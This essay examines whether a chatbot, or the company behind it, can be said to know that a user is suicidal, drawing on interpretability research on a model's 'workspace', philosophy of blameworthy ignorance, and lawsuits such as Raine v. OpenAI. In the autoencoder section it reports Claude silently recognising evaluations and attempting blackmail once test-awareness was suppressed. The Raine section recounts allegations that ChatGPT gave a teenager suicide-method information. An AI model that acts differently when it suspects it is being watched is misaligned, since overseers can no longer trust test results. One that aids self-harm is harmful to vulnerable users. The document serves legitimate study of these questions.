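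They argue that there is no Roberta in the case of a chatbot. Several copies of a model, or even different models, may contribute to one conversation, and outside such dialogues a network behaves much like a plain text predictor. They therefore take the Assistant's apparent beliefs and wishes to be the best available explanation of what it writes. They contrast the Assistant with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in a film. Two people trying to predict Wilson's opinions would have nothing to check their guesses against, whereas they could check guesses about the Assistant against its replies.

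Keeling and Street are replying to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks the lasting companion is an illusion. A data centre in Vancouver might process Owen's remark about next month, and another in Texas might process his request about the dog, with only the text of the conversation connecting the two. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats characters like the Assistant as make-believe. On that view, the Assistant would know things only as Sherlock Holmes does.

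Birch's point is less damaging to a claim about knowledge than to one about identity. A doctor who takes over a ward and reads the notes can know about a patient's allergy even if another doctor discovered it. Similarly, whichever copy of the model was running at eleven o'clock had the whole conversation as its input, so it could have formed the belief then, even if only the text had carried over from earlier.

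#### What the Assistant noticed

If Keeling and Street are right, what the Assistant character knows depends on what we must attribute to it to predict its behaviour, so a probe's reading isn't direct evidence of its knowledge. An editor who had noticed nothing wrong would have sent Owen the same replies. We would have more reason to credit the Assistant with knowledge if it would have answered "Do I seem all right?" by mentioning his job, his sister and his remark about next month.

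Researchers could also look for the difference inside the network. They could have a model write dialogues in which a helper misjudges the other person's mood, then check whether the activations represent the helper's opinion separately from the person's actual mood. Anthropic's patterns for the other speaker's emotion don't settle this, because they don't show whether the speaker who was replying had noticed the emotion. If the activations do represent the two separately, researchers could check whether the network represented the Assistant as aware of Owen's despair in their conversation.

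The network may have represented Owen's despair but written an Assistant who hadn't noticed it. If the network isn't a mind, nobody on the model's side knew. But if it is a mind, the Assistant's ignorance is a poor excuse, just as an actor who sees someone collapse in the front row can't justify carrying on with the scene by saying that Hamlet hasn't noticed. Unlike the actor, who can stop the play, a network can act only through the words it writes, usually as some character, so the most it could have done for Owen was to write an Assistant who noticed.

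## Must the knower have access to what is represented?

Nadia has dinner with an old friend, Tom. All evening she speaks more gently than usual, and twice she changes the subject when someone mentions next summer. On the way home her husband asks how Tom seemed, and she says he seemed well. A week later Tom is in hospital after a suicide attempt. Thinking back, Nadia realizes that she had been treating him as if he were in despair, although it had never occurred to her that anything was wrong.

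She had evidently registered his state, since it affected how she spoke. But she couldn't have mentioned it to her husband, drawn a conclusion from it or decided to stay longer because of it. She had no access to it, meaning that the information wasn't available for her to report, reason with or use in choosing what to do. Something similar happens in blindsight, in which people with damaged vision can guess where an object is more often than chance, while reporting no awareness of it.

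If Nadia didn't know about Tom, a model whose distress representation affects only the tone of its replies may also not know that its user is distressed.

### Blame without awareness

The philosopher Neil Levy holds that people are responsible for an act only if they are aware of the facts that give it its moral character. Tom's despair made it wrong for Nadia to go home and say nothing, but she wasn't aware of his despair, so on this view she isn't to blame. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of Levy's arguments is that we can blame people only if we could reasonably have expected them to act differently. We can reasonably expect only what they could have done through explicit reasoning, and nobody can reason explicitly from something they are unaware of.

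Levy's full requirement is stricter. Like Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman, he thinks people are directly to blame only for doing what they consciously believe at the time to be wrong. Ignorance excuses them unless it results from an earlier act they consciously believed was wrong. If Nadia had noticed Tom's silence over the soup, thought she ought to ask, and kept quiet to avoid a difficult evening, she would be to blame for not finding out. Levy thinks such moments are rare, and he accepts that we should give up much of our ordinary blame. He would presumably excuse many of the people Lepora and Goodin call culpably ignorant.

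Other philosophers relax this requirement but still require some awareness. Ishtiyaque Haji describes Tara, who drinks a third gin and tonic without thinking about whether she should. She seems blameworthy because she believes that getting drunk is wrong, even though the belief isn't on her mind. Philip Robichaud thinks that a driver who believes only that it would be good to check the brake lights, but doesn't check them, can be to blame for the crash that follows. Levy replies that when someone's reasons don't settle a choice, trivial features of the situation will settle it, so we couldn't reasonably have expected them to make the better choice. But even these weaker requirements would excuse Nadia, who had no belief or suspicion about Tom.

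George Sher defends what he calls "responsibility without awareness". On views like his, it can be enough that someone could have noticed. Randolph Clarke gives the example of a house that burns down because someone forgot to turn off the stove. The encyclopedia calls the culprit Frank and adds that he had never forgotten before, and that it had never occurred to him to be more careful. There is no earlier lapse to blame him for, yet his landlord would probably blame him for the fire. In Fernando Rudy-Hiller's version of the view, a person who is unaware of a fact can be to blame under these conditions:

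- The person had the capacity to become aware of the fact.
- They had a fair opportunity to use that capacity.
- They should have been aware of it.

Nadia seems to meet all three, since she had a whole evening with a close friend and was already responding to his mood. Her gentleness even counts against her, because it suggests she had the information she needed, though for Levy her gentleness makes no difference.

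Critics reply that many of these cases do involve an earlier choice. A pilot who takes off without noticing that a safety lock is still engaged may have skipped the checklist. Views like Sher's also have to explain what it means to have a capacity that one doesn't use. Nadia missed Tom's despair, but her record with other friends would be some evidence that she could have noticed it.

These are theories of blame, and most of the philosophers who defend them write about awareness or true belief instead of knowledge. Someone could agree with Sher that Nadia is to blame and still deny that she knew. The difference matters less for complicity, because culpable ignorance also satisfies the knowledge condition.

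### Finding the words a model is disposed to say

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, is a theory of why people can report only some of what their brains process. It holds that the brain contains many specialized processors working in parallel, and that we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar structure in Claude models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers take no position on whether the models feel anything.

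Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, ranks words by how strongly a model's activations dispose it to say them, now or later. It works in three steps:

1. Take a text and calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change.
2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 texts.
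3. Multiply the activations by this average, then convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, just as the model does with its last layer.

word scores = conversion to vocabulary (average Jacobian × activations)

The averaging matters because a pattern can promote different words in different contexts. Suppose researchers slightly strengthen one pattern in three texts and record how much the scores of three words rise.

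| Text | "danger" | "ice" | "brakes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child walks onto a frozen pond | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A lorry speeds up on a hill | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A man stands alone at a party | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **0.3** | **0.3** |

Another word rises more in two of the texts, but "danger" rises most on average, so it is the word that the pattern generally promotes. The lens can therefore detect a concept that the model never mentions in the conversation.

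The lens also provides a pattern for each word, which researchers can add, remove or swap for another. The J-space consists of everything that can be formed by adding together a small number of these patterns, usually at most 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, and its contents make sense only in the layers from about a third of the way through the network to shortly before the output.

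### What the J-space does

A model might be able to report information that it doesn't use for anything else. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens's readings for the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

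The researchers also built representations of such unspoken concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically contained 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space. So most of the effect on reasoning seems to pass through the J-space.

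#### Counting characters without a number in mind

The next experiment is closer to Nadia's dinner. When a model continues a text whose lines are about the same length, it has to track how many characters each line contains. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 such passages with different tasks and, in the J-space, replaced any count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. Here are the results for one passage.

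| Task | Do numbers appear in the J-space? | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | No | Line breaks in about the right place | No change |
| Say how long the line is | Yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | F | S |

The pattern was much the same across 11 passages. The count guided the line breaks from outside the J-space, but entered the J-space when the model had to report the count or reason with it.

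In a related test, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had been in the J-space during that task too. Information can therefore be in the J-space without affecting everything the model does.

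Neither test found a fact that the model used but couldn't report. The character count was available as soon as a task required it, whereas Nadia still got it wrong when her husband asked her directly about Tom. Information outside the J-space may be unavailable to a model, or it may just not have been asked for.

#### Asking the model

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, added patterns to models' activations and found that the models could sometimes report what he had added. In a variant of this experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added a word pattern while it read the user's message. The model named the right concept in most trials. It seldom named the concept when they added only the part of its representation outside the J-space, even at several times the strength.

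Such reports can be right about what is in the J-space but wrong about how it got there. When the researchers added nothing and made the model's reply begin with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", which was already in the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) recall earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it did it. That is a better parallel to Nadia, because the model couldn't report the process even when asked.

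#### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten strongest word patterns at every position and gave the model 14 tasks. Its score on questions like the one about the spider fell to almost zero, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text about as well as before. This might suggest that a model needs no workspace to tell that Owen sounds unhappy, although the researchers deliberately spared any word the model was about to say, so "negative" may have survived in the J-space because it was the answer.

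A milder version of the removal affected how several Claude models wrote about people's feelings. When asked to describe someone waiting by the phone for news they dreaded, the models still gave details about the person, but the descriptions read more like a log of events. If that generalizes, a model without a J-space might describe Owen's evening accurately but leave out what it was like for him.

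### What the critics accept

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark. They have long argued that a conscious machine would need to make information globally available and to monitor itself, and they see clear signs of global availability in Claude and preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They also note that the brain's workspace keeps information active through loops, whereas a model like Claude passes it through the layers once per token. In people, a faint stimulus tends either to fade away or to set off a sudden burst of activity across the brain, which they call ignition. Claude does settle sharply on one reading of an ambiguous word partway through its layers, but they are not sure that its limits resemble ours.

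Some tests that grew out of their discussions with Anthropic are relevant to Owen's case. People seem to need conscious access to link two events that occur a second or two apart. In a version of the test for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word only when other words came between the two. A model might likewise need its J-space to connect a request about a dog with a remark made an hour earlier.

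In another test, Claude read a passage that implied a country, such as France, and had to name a different one. Removing the pattern for the implied country from the earlier workspace layers made Claude fail about five times as often, although it could still name that country when asked. So the J-space seems to help a model hold back its most obvious response, which for Owen's chatbot was another edit.

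Butlin, Shiller and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI, wrote one of the invited replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They find strong evidence that models can report and reason with a privileged set of representations, but are less sure that these form a unified stream. Some representations might be available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through separate mechanisms. If so, a model could have access to a representation of Owen's risk when answering a question about him but not when deciding how to respond to a request for a shorter letter.

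In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports similar results in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. But his team's tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because that model is weaker or the setup had mistakes.

#### Can the theory fail?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has a more basic objection. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he points out that the J-lens selects representations by how readily the model would report them. Researchers also rely on reports to judge what someone is conscious of. A theory that equates consciousness with reportable information therefore can't be shown to be wrong, because the prediction and the test both depend on reports.

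Hoel thinks the workspace theory differs from this trivial one only in claiming that the workspace stops before the final layers, where the readings mostly match the next word. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they drew this boundary somewhat after the fact. Hoel also cites an early analysis of open models that didn't find the three distinct groups of layers seen in Sonnet 4.5.

This is a serious problem for inferring experience from the J-space, but less of one for claims about access, which includes reasoning and choice of action as well as report. The lens detects only what a model is disposed to say, so finding that changes to those representations redirect the model's reasoning was a further discovery. The Spanish passages show that reportable information can be present and make no difference to a task that depends on the language, which answers Hoel's question about how such information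 could fail to be involved in reasoning.

### Turning activations into sentences

The J-lens produces lists of single words. A list with "suicide", "letter" and "dog" in it doesn't show who is at risk, or whether anyone is. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces whole passages instead. It uses two further copies of the model. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals:

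score = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the activations differ from their mean by 10 on this measure and the rebuilt activations differ from the originals by 3, the score is 0.7. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers applied the method to tests of Claude. The descriptions showed signs that Claude recognized a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files, the figure was 16%, although Claude never said it suspected a test.

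The method can also reveal unspoken assumptions about a user. In a conversation involving suicide and self-harm, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

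None of this shows what the model had access to. Training rewards the describing copy for extracting anything that helps to rebuild the activations, so it may describe information that the original model could never report. But a model that doesn't mention a suspicion might state it if asked. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues provides better evidence. They removed words such as "fake" and "scenario" from the J-space during the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 then said that it was in a test 3% of the time instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Nanda suggests that the change may partly have stopped the model from writing certain words, which would then have affected the rest of its reasoning.

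The descriptions also contain made-up details. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions tend to be right about themes even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

Suppose an expert working for Owen's sister ran the method on his last message and it returned "a man saying goodbye before ending his life". The farewell might be accurate, but the suicide, which is the part she needs to prove, might be a detail that the describing copy added because the two so often go together.

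### Inside the workspace or outside it

Both cases here assume that at eleven o'clock Owen's model represented his risk of suicide and not just his sadness. In the first, the risk representation was in the J-space while the model wrote the line about the dog. In the second, it was outside the J-space but still made the reply a little gentler. The character counts are a reason to divide the second case by whether a question could have brought the representation into the J-space. The table shows whether, under each theory, the model was aware enough of Owen's risk to be blamed, if models can be blamed at all.

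| View | Inside | Outside, but available when asked | Outside and unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Yes | No | No |
| Haji | Yes | Yes, if the model already believed it | No |
| Sher | Yes | Yes, if the model could and should have noticed without being asked | No |
| Any representation that guides behaviour is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts assume that the J-space is a fair guide to access, and they cover only the first of the three facts, that the user is at risk. Levy would also require the model to believe consciously that its reply was wrong. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues hints at what that might look like. They made Sonnet 4.5 begin a reply by choosing an option it had said it didn't prefer, and the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option anyway. If a "BUT" had appeared as Owen's model began the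 line about the dog, it would have suggested an unspoken objection, though not what the objection was.

On Sher's view, a lot depends on what a model would notice without being asked. Suppose that in 100 conversations, including Owen's, users show signs like his while asking for help with letters, recipes and tax forms. If the risk representation entered the J-space in 95 of them but not in Owen's, the model's failure would be like Frank's with the stove. If it never entered unless someone asked about the user, it would be hard to say that the model could have noticed. The model would be more like a guest who has never used a gas stove and doesn't know that it needs turning off.

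#### Which case is more likely

In a small test of nine prompts, each user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help, such as with preserving a late relative's letters. Words like "sorry" and "grief" appeared at or near the top of the J-lens readings while the model was still reading the message. In another test, similar to the earlier one with the cheerful user, "safe" appeared in the harmless version and "dangerous" in the life-threatening one. So when a model is asked for practical help, its J-space can represent the user's trouble even if the user doesn't ask about it.

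However, these users mentioned their trouble openly, and the model went on to express sympathy for the deaths. The J-space also has limited room. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present there at a time. When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals. Owen's remark that everyone would get on better without him came just before a request for a shorter letter, and the request could have displaced it in much the same way. Attention could still retrieve the remark later, but only if something prompted the retrieval.

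Even if "sorry" had appeared, it might have been part of the Assistant's coming reply rather than the model's representation of Owen. The version without assistant training was much less likely to show such words before its own turn. This bears on whether the network or the Assistant is the knower. If training fills the J-space with the Assistant's reactions, finding Owen's risk there would be some evidence that the Assistant had noticed it. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because words such as "fictional" and "disclaimer" appear there when the model plays another character, and they presumably don't express that character's thoughts.

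### An experiment on suicidal risk

The main experiments in the workspace paper separate the two cases for languages and character counts, not for a user's distress. The bereavement test comes closest, but in it the researchers only read the J-space and didn't change anything. A test for suicidal risk could combine their methods:

1. Write pairs of conversations in which a user wants help with a letter. One user gives indirect signs of being suicidal, and the other is just as sad but safe.
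2. Train a probe to tell the two kinds of user apart, and split its pattern into a J-space part and a remainder. A probe is necessary because no single word may capture suicidal risk. If it can't tell the users apart, there may be no risk representation to test.
3. Measure both parts while the model edits the letter and nobody has asked about the user.
4. After the conversation, ask whether the user is at risk, and ask something that requires reasoning from the answer, such as whether a relative should call tonight. A model's activations depend only on the text so far, so these questions can't alter the measurements from step 3.
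5. Swap each part for the one from the safe user and see which answers and edits change. Compare the results with random changes of the same size.

The three possibilities predict different results.

| Result | Inside | Outside, but available when asked | Outside and unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The J-space part shows risk during editing | Yes | No | No |
| The model tells the two users apart when asked | Yes | Yes | No |
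| Swapping the remainder changes the edits | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

The last column would describe a model like Nadia, which responds to a user's danger and sincerely denies having noticed it.

If the representation is available only when someone asks for it, training might change that. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks with questions such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained it on thoughtful answers. In later tests without these questions, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in its J-space, and its average dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing those words raised the score back to 0.22. Researchers could try the same training with the question "Is this person safe?", then check whether the representation becomes available unprompted while the model edits letters for people like Owen.

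## Does the company know what its model registers?

Owen's sister would probably sue the company, because a model has no money and no court treats it as a person. The best-known suit of this kind is based on what OpenAI's monitoring systems allegedly recorded and what its staff decided, not on a model's activations.

### 377 flagged messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on the model GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that OpenAI's moderation classifier scored every message and image he sent.

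| Allegation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 90% | 23 |
| Flags per week in December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flags per week by April 2025 | more than 20 |
| Score of the last image he sent | 0% |

More than half of the flags had scores of 50% or less, and only 6% scored above 90%. The increase from week to week is probably better evidence of danger than any single score. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's technology could have found such patterns across whole conversations, but not that OpenAI used it to do so.

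The 0% score was for an image that, according to his parents, showed preparations for suicide. The score is evidence that OpenAI did not know of the danger that night, but also that its classifier was not good enough.

The complaint presents these figures as OpenAI's own records but does not explain there how the lawyers got them. The family could not have used the court to demand internal records before suing, and OpenAI offers a moderation classifier to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run Adam's messages through it after his death. If so, the scores show what a classifier could have detected, not what OpenAI had on its servers at the time.

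Meanwhile, according to the complaint, ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he seek help, but it also gave him information about methods, advised him not to open up to his mother for now, and offered to help with a letter to his parents. OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or alerted his parents. In March he asked ChatGPT whether it would consider him suicidal, and it replied that he was describing suicidal ideation. If the transcript is accurate, the model could report his risk when asked, whereas no one can show that Owen's model could do the same.

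The parents amended their suit in October 2025. The *First Amended Complaint* repeats the figures for the flags. But a summary from the family's side, also headed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), says the legal theory changed from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. It alleges that OpenAI twice removed safeguards against suicide to increase engagement. This claim concerns decisions people made, so it could succeed even if the classifier had flagged nothing.

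OpenAI responded in November, arguing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times" and that he had told the chatbot that people ignored his cries for help, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death and that he had been at risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam for breaking its terms of use, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

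OpenAI's defence is about causation, but it is slightly awkward for the company on knowledge. A chatbot that referred someone to crisis resources a hundred times may have been responding only to certain words, but it would be hard to argue that nothing in the system had registered a problem.

### The suits of 2026

The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated the Raines' suit with eleven others in February and paused them until a trial judge could take over. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. OpenAI later said that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases, and the total has since reached at least 33. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. In early December,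 the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

Many of the newer suits blame the chatbot's design. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's suit alleging that the design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers another, in which a man blames a lack of safeguards for his suicide attempt. A design claim doesn't require that anyone at the company knew about a particular user.

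*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes a claim of negligent undertaking. This applies when someone takes on a protective task, even if not required to, and does it so carelessly that they increase the danger or fail someone who relied on them. A company that tells users it monitors them for signs of crisis may have taken on such a task.

Some suits over violence against others make more direct claims about knowledge. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that seven families of victims allege OpenAI decided not to warn the police about the shooter's violent conversations with ChatGPT. If the families can prove this, they will have shown that somebody at the company knew enough to make a decision, without needing a theory of what the model knew. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, by contrast, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT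 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

A federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a separate wrongful-death suit in favour of the California cases, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which specific risks the company knew about. Daily Journal reports his view that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. Similarly, a company can know that some people tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts without knowing that Adam Raine did.

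Published accounts of these later suits don't mention activations either. When the Raines' original complaint says that ChatGPT "recognized a medical emergency", its evidence is what the chatbot wrote. A court could also consider evidence from the model's activations, because they depend only on its weights and its input. If OpenAI kept both, including any hidden instructions and stored memories in the input, an expert could rerun an old conversation and get almost the same activations. A probe could then show what the model had represented at the time, but not that anyone at OpenAI had known it.

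### How a company comes to know something

Courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. Under California's Civil Code, if an agent has notice of something and ought to pass it on, the employer has notice of it too. If a member of OpenAI's review team had read Owen's conversation, the company could hardly say it was unaware of his remarks.

Some penalties require knowledge among a company's leaders. In California, a company generally owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or approved the misconduct. This may be one reason the Raines' amended complaint relies so heavily on managers' decisions about safeguards, and not only on flags that managers may never see.

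#### Adding up what employees know

Sometimes no single employee knows enough. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. A customer had repeatedly taken out more than $10,000 at a time by presenting several smaller cheques together. The trial judge had told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, and others knew the other parts, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that a company could otherwise avoid knowing things by dividing up the work.

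Other courts are more cautious. In a 2010 case about the government contractor SAIC, a different federal appeals court refused to let a jury find that a company had guilty knowledge by combining separate pieces of innocent knowledge. The worry is that if knowledge can be combined this way, a company with 10,000 employees "knows" almost everything, including things nobody could have put together.

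Pooling employees' knowledge would help Owen's sister if one employee knew that the chatbot did badly in long conversations and another had seen a list of users with rising distress scores. It would help her much less if the scores were on a server and no employee had seen them. In the Bank of New England case, the court combined what human tellers and managers knew. Adding a machine's score to what employees knew assumes that the score already counts as knowledge.

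#### Wilful blindness

The US Supreme Court set out the usual test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A company in Hong Kong had copied a rival's fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied anything. The Court treated the company as knowing about the patent, because it met two conditions:

- It believed there was a high probability that the fact existed.
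- It took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

Neglecting to check does not amount to wilful blindness. The Court wanted to keep wilful blindness separate from recklessness, in which a person merely runs a risk, and negligence, in which a person merely should have been aware of one.

Whether a chatbot company meets the first condition depends on which fact it is avoiding. The company can't have believed that Owen was probably suicidal if nobody there had heard of him, but it could be practically certain that some of its users were. The plaintiffs' memorandum in the coordinated cases cites OpenAI's figure of over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about a million people a week.

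Suppose an engineer proposes a probe for suicide risk, and a manager cancels the project after writing that the results would look terrible in court. This looks like wilful blindness about whether the model often fails people at risk, but it is doubtful that it is also wilful blindness about Owen. A hotel manager who disconnects the smoke alarms knows that a fire could go undetected, but doesn't know from this that there is a fire in room 12.

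Most of the families' claims don't depend on whether the company knew what its model registered. Negligence requires only that the company should have known of a danger, and a product's design can be defective regardless of what anyone knew. The company's knowledge matters more for accusations closer to complicity. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack, even though they allegedly knew that the group behind it used their services. Offering services open to everyone, with a general awareness that some users were bad, was too remote from the attack. A chatbot that writes to one person for three hours is less remote, but a company that knows only the statistics is in a position somewhat similar to that of the social media companies.

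### Is an unread flag anyone's knowledge?

A tenant writes to her landlord about a smell of gas, and the letter lies unopened on his desk for a week. He doesn't know about the leak, but few people would accept that as an excuse. American commercial law likewise distinguishes knowledge, which somebody must actually have, from notice, which can arise when a message is received. An organization has notice of a message from the time the message would have reached the right person if the organization had reasonable routines for passing on important information.

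That rule concerns business dealings, not deaths, but it fits machine flags rather well. An unread flag isn't knowledge in this strict sense, but it may be notice, depending on what a company with reasonable routines would have done with it. A reasonable company might not have someone read one message scored at 51%, but it would probably have someone look when flags for one teenager rose from two or three a week to more than 20.

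A flag differs from the letter in an important way, because the tenant knew about the gas, whereas a flag may come from a program that has computed a number without any person knowing of the danger. American law traditionally treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents whose knowledge passes to an employer. So a company doesn't learn of a user's danger from its classifier the way it would from a night-shift employee.

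One alternative is to look at what the programmers knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades between computer programs at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority asked what its programmer had known and intended. This works less well for a language model, because the program in that case always did the same thing in the same circumstances, and nobody at an AI company writes the numbers that make a model represent despair.

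The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis takes the opposite approach in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He argues that the law should sometimes treat companies as knowing what is on their servers, because otherwise they could escape liability by replacing employees with algorithms. He adapts an idea from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, whose 1998 paper *The Extended Mind* describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers think he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, since the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

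Otto always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts what he finds in it. By that standard, a classifier score that automatically triggers a banner with helplines is a fairly good candidate for part of the company's mind, because the company relies on it even though nobody reads it. A score that goes into a log nobody opens is a poor candidate. A distress representation inside the chat model is harder to place. The company relies on the model to write replies, so if the representation affects those replies, the company is in some sense using it. But without a probe, the company can't look up the distress as Otto looks up an address.

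Diamantis's proposal would need a limit of this kind. If a company knew everything on its servers, it would know every secret in millions of conversations, including conversations its own privacy rules forbid its staff to read.

### Companies that could look inside

In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast a warning, but the tugs had no working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, and the owners said they had done no less than their competitors. Judge Learned Hand ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a necessary precaution.

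A developer that could probe for suicidal risk and doesn't may be in the same position as the tug owners. The information may already be in the model, just as the weather reports were already being broadcast, and the developer lacks only a way to read it. The developer would then be culpably ignorant. But the comparison depends on how well probes work. Radios reliably picked up weather reports in 1928, whereas there is still little evidence that a probe can distinguish suicidal risk from sadness in someone as indirect as Owen.

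Developers are getting better tools for reading what their models register. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. He adds that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This doesn't show that any of Anthropic's monitors checks users for suicidal risk, but it makes it harder for a developer to argue that reading activations in a live service is impractical.

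A company that runs such a monitor also has its readings, and a family's lawyers can ask for them. The table shows how the evidence might differ in four versions of Owen's case, assuming the probe is good enough to be useful.

| What the company did | What the evidence would be | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered a probe | A reading an expert obtains later | The company should have known, if a reasonable developer would have used a probe |
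| Cancelled one to avoid the results | The same reading, plus the manager's message | Wilful blindness about the danger to users in general |
| Ran one but let nobody see the results | A reading from that night | Notice of Owen's risk, if reasonable routines would have brought it to someone |
| Ran one, and an employee read the result | The reading and the employee's testimony | Knowledge of what the reading indicated |

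Even the last row doesn't establish that the company knew Owen was suicidal, because a positive reading may well be wrong. But an employee who sees one and does nothing has at least ignored a reason to check.

### Does liability discourage looking?

A lawyer might advise a company not to run the probe at all, since nobody can subpoena a reading that doesn't exist. Online services once faced a similar incentive not to look. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material it hadn't reviewed. In 1995 another court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress thought this punished the more responsible company, and in 1996 it passed Section 230, which among other things protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. Lawyers still disagree about whether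 Section 230 covers a chatbot's own replies.

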